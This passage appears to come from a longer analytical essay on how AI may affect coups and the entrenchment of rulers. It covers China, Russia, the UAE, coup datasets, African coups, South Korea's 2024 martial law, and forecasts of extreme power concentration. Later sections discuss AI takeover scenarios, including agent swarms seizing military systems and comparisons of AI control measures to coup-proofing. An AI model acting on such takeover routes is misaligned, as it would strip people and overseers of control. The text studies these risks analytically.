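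The industry could unsettle the regime less directly. According to an essay in Fortune (2026) on autocracies that opened their economies, party officials and military officers may see a new business class as a threat to their influence. A dictator who favours the newcomers can lose the old elite's support and risk a coup. This danger is greatest where the elite is strong, and the purges suggest that China's is weak.

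China's best models are still some months behind the best American ones, and the United States is trying to limit Chinese companies' access to chips. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a briefing that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres because they could not import them. The Business Times reported in November that one of them, Moonshot, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

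These controls reduce the chance that China's ruler will gain a decisive strategic advantage over other countries. They do much less to prevent entrenchment, because comparing officials' bank records with their property does not require the world's best model. They also have little bearing on a coup inside China, where a plotter would need better AI than others in the country have, even if it was worse than American AI. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, which makes such a lead harder to get.

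### Russia and the United Arab Emirates

Most autocracies cannot build frontier AI. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. But according to The Insider, sanctions force Russia to import chips through semi-legal schemes at inflated prices. On December 2, 2026, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) describes how the government restricts access to these models and how a new law adds Russia's "spiritual and moral values" to the rules for AI.

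Those measures control what citizens read but do little to help Putin watch his own commanders. Prigozhin's march showed that an armed insider could get a long way before anyone stopped him. For the next few years, Putin will probably continue to depend on people more than Xi does.

The United Arab Emirates has the money to buy AI systems that it cannot build itself. In 2026 its prime minister announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Its main AI project is a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The people best placed to turn the rulers' AI systems against them would therefore be foreigners working for American companies under American law.

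Gunitsky compares this with the old practice of hiring foreign guards. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a battalion of foreign soldiers to put down internal revolts. Foreigners have few ties to local factions, so a rival within the ruling family would find it harder to recruit them.

Emirati rulers can use American AI to become safer from their relatives and officials, but only while the United States allows it. Anthropic released its Fable model on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A state that had handed half its work to such a model would have lost access to it for more than two weeks. In a succession struggle,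 the US government could help one side by cutting off the other's access.

### Protest, and the soldiers who face it

A ruler can also fall to a mass uprising. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright consider mass protest the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime today, according to Democracy Digest's summary of their work. They also found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since. Digital surveillance may have contributed, but most of that increase came before today's AI.

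AI has since made repression cheaper. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, report that the average country's score for digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and think the spread of AI was a big factor. With AI, security forces can search messages, bank records and location data much faster than by hand, and falling costs mean that poorer states can now afford to do this too. The scores do not show how much of the rise was due to AI and how much to leaders who had become more repressive anyway.

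Feldstein and Joshi also describe technology helping rulers' opponents. In Hungary, new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters unseat a powerful incumbent, and young protesters with smartphones forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh. These cases owe more to social media than to AI, though, and Hungary still held elections the government could lose. Organising is much harder in China, where facial recognition and movement tracking make it difficult for dissidents to stay anonymous, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* explains.

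Protests affect coups because they force soldiers to choose whether to fire on a crowd, and soldiers who refuse may back someone other than the ruler. If surveillance stops crowds from forming, soldiers never face that choice, and a plotter loses one of the best opportunities for a coup.

### Which of the two is more likely

Through 2035, AI will probably make entrenchment more likely and successful coups against established rulers less likely. The effect should be strongest in China, which has its own models, a disciplined party and a leader who has already removed most of his possible rivals. A ruler can start monitoring subordinates with existing technology and gradually improve the monitoring. Plotters have to recruit one another while the ruler watches, and they will seldom have better AI than the state.

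Two periods could be exceptions. The first is as automation approaches, when commanders might attempt a coup before they become unnecessary and engineers have the most influence over whom the machines will obey. The second is the succession. Xi is 73 and Putin is 74, so both will be over 80 by 2035. If the systems that protected a ruler pass to whoever controls them when he dies, his security chief or chief engineer might need only a few hours' head start on the rest of the leadership to take power.

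## Coup-prone states, past coups and forecasts that compare countries

Most coups happen in poor or recently unstable countries, and very few happen in the countries that lead in AI. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts in 94 states. About half of these (227) succeeded, which they define as the plotters holding power for at least seven days.

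| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |

A region's record can change. The Americas had nearly a third of these attempts, but Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reported in 2022 that only one coup had succeeded there since 1991.

By 2024 the updated list had 491 coup attempts, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes. The attempts occurred over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an average country faced an attempt about once every 25 years and a successful one about once every 50.

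### What the count leaves out

Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier datasets, kept 450 and added seven of their own. They dropped 167 because nobody had openly tried to take power. Most of those were plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. Under this rule, if AI surveillance exposes conspiracies early, the list will include fewer coups even if just as many officers are conspiring.

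Powell and Thyne also dropped 52 cases in which a leader already in office seized extra powers, because their definition requires an attempt to unseat the leader. Adding these executive coups would raise the total by only about a ninth. But they came across these cases while looking for something else, so the true number is probably higher.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The center also classified the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 as an attempted coup. How rare coups appear to be in rich democracies therefore depends partly on the definition used.

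### The coups since 2020

Coups have become more common again since 2020, almost entirely in Africa. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven successful coups there between 2020 and 2025, in nine countries, with two each in Mali and Burkina Faso. Index on Censorship counts 13 attempts in Africa from 2021 to 2023, of which eight succeeded. The latest attempt on Powell and Thyne's list was in Niger on August 29, 2026. They entered it provisionally and said that substantial revisions to their data would follow, so all these totals may change.

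The "coup belt" across the Sahel and Sudan was already among the poorest regions in the world, according to Africa in Fact, and several of its governments have spent a decade failing to defeat Islamist insurgents. The United Nations Development Programme separates root causes, such as weak institutions, from the political developments and immediate triggers that precede a coup, and UNDP (2026) applied this scheme to events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin in 2025. A coup also tends to lead to what political scientists call the coup trap, in which another coup becomes more likely because the first showed other officers that it can be done.

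The next coup is therefore most likely to happen in one of these countries. AI will not end poverty or insurgencies there by 2035, and most of the root causes of coups will remain.

### Why the record may mislead

The record of past coups is a much weaker guide to rich democracies, partly because even a long period without coups cannot rule out a small risk. If something has never happened in *n* independent trials, we can rule out only probabilities above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Suppose thirty rich democracies have each gone forty years without a successful coup. Those 1,200 country-years would be compatible with a risk of up to 0.25% a year in each country, or about 2% by 2035. The true risk may be far lower, but 1,200 country-years are too few to establish that.

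The larger problem is that every coup on the list needed people. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians led only a small number. Civilian leaders had to persuade someone who commanded troops. If loyal AI removed the need for people, as Davidson and colleagues think it could, we could learn little from past coups about countries whose main protection was that soldiers would refuse to take part.

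This objection applies only where machines replace people. Mali and Niger will not have automated armies by 2035 unless they buy the technology from abroad, so the record of past coups should remain a fairly good guide there. It is least reliable for the United States and China, which are likely to automate first.

### AI bought from abroad

A coup-prone state can buy or rent some useful AI without building any. Foreign companies sell camera networks, phone-hacking tools and armed drones, and anyone can download a capable language model.

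Surveillance should help the ruler, as it does in China, but in a weak state it can also help the officers who run it plot a coup. High-ranking officers are the largest group among coup leaders, and they would also run a new surveillance system. In Niger in 2023, the head of the presidential guard overthrew the president. If a president gives such a commander software for finding traitors, the commander can also use it to find unhappy officers who might join him.

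AI-generated propaganda costs even less, and a few cases are documented. In January 2023, a few months after Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022, videos circulated in which AI-generated presenters urged people to support the junta. In December 2025, millions of people watched a fake AI-generated news report announcing a coup in France. Nothing happened in France, where people could see for themselves that there was no coup. In a capital where soldiers had already blocked the roads and cut the phone lines, a similar video might persuade a hesitant garrison that the coup had succeeded.

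Suspicion that a video was made with AI can also do damage. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had been ill abroad for months when he appeared in a stiff, odd-looking New Year's address at the end of 2018. Some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the state radio station and said the speech had strengthened their doubts about his ability to govern. The coup failed within hours, and later analyses of the address found no evidence of manipulation.

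There is no well-documented case of AI playing an important part in seizing power, either in the African coups since 2020 or in Myanmar's 2021 coup. In these coups, soldiers detained presidents and read statements on television, much as they did in the 1960s.

Drones are unlikely to change that soon. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all bought armed drones from Turkey, but crews still have to arm, launch and fly them. A ruler might one day buy a small force of robots to guard the palace, which would be much easier than automating an army and would protect him from the people most likely to overthrow him. He would then depend on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, and on its government for permission to keep using the robots, much as the Emirates depend on American AI. Nobody can withdraw a model that has already been downloaded, so plotters could rely on AI for advice and forged broadcasts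 more safely than on AI that carries weapons.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's failed martial law shows more clearly what automation would change, because it needed the cooperation of many people and many of them hesitated. The country is a rich democracy, although it had military coups in 1961 and 1979. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes the case because President Yoon Suk Yeol already held office.

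At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can require the president to lift martial law. To keep it in force, Yoon had to stop them from meeting. He needed the police to close the gates, special forces to take the building, and intelligence officers to find the politicians he wanted to arrest.

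The special forces were late because the officers who controlled the restricted airspace over Seoul held up their helicopters for about 40 minutes when nobody would explain the purpose of the flight. The police let some lawmakers into parliament and kept others out, and several of those shut out climbed the fence. Parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors while a crowd gathered outside.

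The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not do it. Yoon denied giving the order. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said he refused when the military's counterintelligence commander asked him to help locate politicians on an arrest list. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops soon began to leave, and Yoon gave in at about 4:30. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

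Robots that put the president's orders first would have sealed the gates and emptied the chamber, preventing the 190 lawmakers from voting. But two of the delays depended on office work, which AI can take over much sooner than it can replace soldiers. An automated system could have approved the helicopter flights at once, putting troops in the building while many lawmakers were still on their way. Software with access to phone records could have located the people on the arrest list without asking Hong. A competent AI adviser might also have told Yoon to surround the Assembly before he went on television.

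Machines trained to obey the law would have been more useful to the Assembly than to Yoon. South Korea's constitution does not let a president suspend the legislature, even under martial law, so such machines should have refused to enter the chamber. Once the Assembly voted to lift martial law, the machines would have had a clear instruction to leave.

Even if Yoon had seized the building, he would have faced the crowd, the courts and a hostile public the next morning, and he might have lost the longer struggle that followed. Still, the case shows that a rich democracy can come within a few hours of an executive coup, and that AI could remove some of the obstacles well before robot armies exist.

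### Torges's forecast

The most detailed recent forecast does not fill the gap in the historical record, because it estimates the risk of extreme power concentration rather than where a coup is most likely. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future of civilisation. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were only a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the routes he considers would add about 12 percentage points to the overall risk.

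Torges considers the head of the most advanced autocracy, the head of the most advanced democracy, and the heads of frontier AI companies. He leaves out individual officers and intelligence officials because he considers them less likely to succeed, so his forecast does not cover coup-prone states.

Most of the risk Torges describes involves a head of government. One of his two largest routes, to which he gives 2–10%, is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, perhaps by stealing models, sabotaging competitors or investing on a scale that no democracy would match. The other is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Routes involving a company leader come to only about 8%, because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it. That figure seems to leave out the alliance, in which the government is a partner. Torges also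 includes a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states to share control.

Torges gets the total by adding the midpoints of his ranges, so the autocratic route counts as 6%. Adding the routes is reasonable, since only one group can end up in control, but the choice of midpoint matters. For a range of 2% to 10%, someone who thinks in multiples might prefer the geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 10, which is about 4.5%. If every route's figure fell in the same proportion, the total would drop from 23% to about 17%. He says the total could reasonably be a few points lower.

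A bigger uncertainty is whether control of one country would lead to control of the world. Torges puts the chance of a country gaining a decisive strategic advantage at about 70%, and every route except the deal between leaders depends on such an advantage. Halving that figure to 35% would halve the probability of those routes and leave the total above 11.5%. If the deal accounted for 3 of the current 23 percentage points, for example, the other 20 would fall to 10 and the new total would be 13%.

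These figures are little help in judging where a national coup is most likely. The autocratic route involves no coup at home, because the ruler already controls the state and only has to defeat foreign rivals. Subtracting its 6 points leaves 17 for everything else. Dividing 17 by 0.7, to include cases in which somebody seizes a leading country but not the world, gives about 24%. That is a rough ceiling on the domestic part of his forecast, since it still includes the deal between leaders, who may already hold power lawfully.

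Torges's 2–10% forecast also covers the rest of the century rather than the years to 2035. He expects autocracies to do better if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, because they save more and have fewer regulatory barriers. Their present lag matters more over a shorter period, so the forecast gives less reason to worry about an autocracy overtaking the democracies by 2035 than the 2–10% figure might suggest.

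### How hard it is to take hard power

Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that people who write about AI takeovers greatly underestimate armies. He points out that the American armed forces have more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and that most of their equipment is operated by people, guarded and not connected to the internet. He was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with full control of the internet and the power grid.

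He also doubts that the military will hand over control quickly. Some American cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Each obstacle might be surmountable, but a takeover would require overcoming all of them.

Steckler is writing about rogue AI, which would have to take weapons away from the people who hold them. A president already commands those people, so Yoon could send troops to parliament by ordering them there. A coup also doesn't have to defeat the whole army. Steckler's argument is therefore much stronger against a company leader who hopes to seize military systems from outside, and against Torges's 70% estimate for dominance over other countries, than against an executive coup.

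Steckler's point about slow procurement does apply to a president. If the armed forces take decades to replace their equipment, no president will have an army of loyal robots by 2035. A war could speed up procurement, and a plotter would need to automate only the units around the capital. But Steckler gives good reason to think that a president attempting a coup in the next few years would have to rely on soldiers.

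### Whether the percentages mean anything

The political scientist Gunitsky objects to this kind of forecast altogether. In *We're all going to die?* (2026), he distinguishes risk, where past cases show how likely something is, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases. He was responding to AI leaders who had put the chance of human extinction at 10%, 20% or more, and wrote that treating such numbers like lottery odds creates "an illusion of precision". His essay appeared two months before Torges's, but the criticism also applies to the 23%, because nobody has ever taken over the world with AI and there is no record to check the figure against.

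Gunitsky accepts such numbers as statements of personal confidence, and Torges presents his in much that way, as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model based on more gut estimates. They are still useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. For example, a reader who thinks nuclear weapons would stop any one country from dominating the rest can change the 70% to 10%, which removes most of the total.

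The objection is weaker against forecasts of ordinary coups, which can draw on hundreds of past cases. A forecaster can say with some confidence that Niger is more likely than Norway to have a coup next year. An AI-enabled coup in the United States or China has no past cases, so an estimate has to be based on who commands the soldiers, who controls the AI and how soon AI could replace the soldiers. Gunitsky himself thinks political science has more to offer here than a probability. He compares aligning AI to the old problem of controlling an army strong enough to overthrow the government it protects. He also compares safety measures, such as isolating a model, to coup-proofing, because both limit what a powerful subordinate can do.
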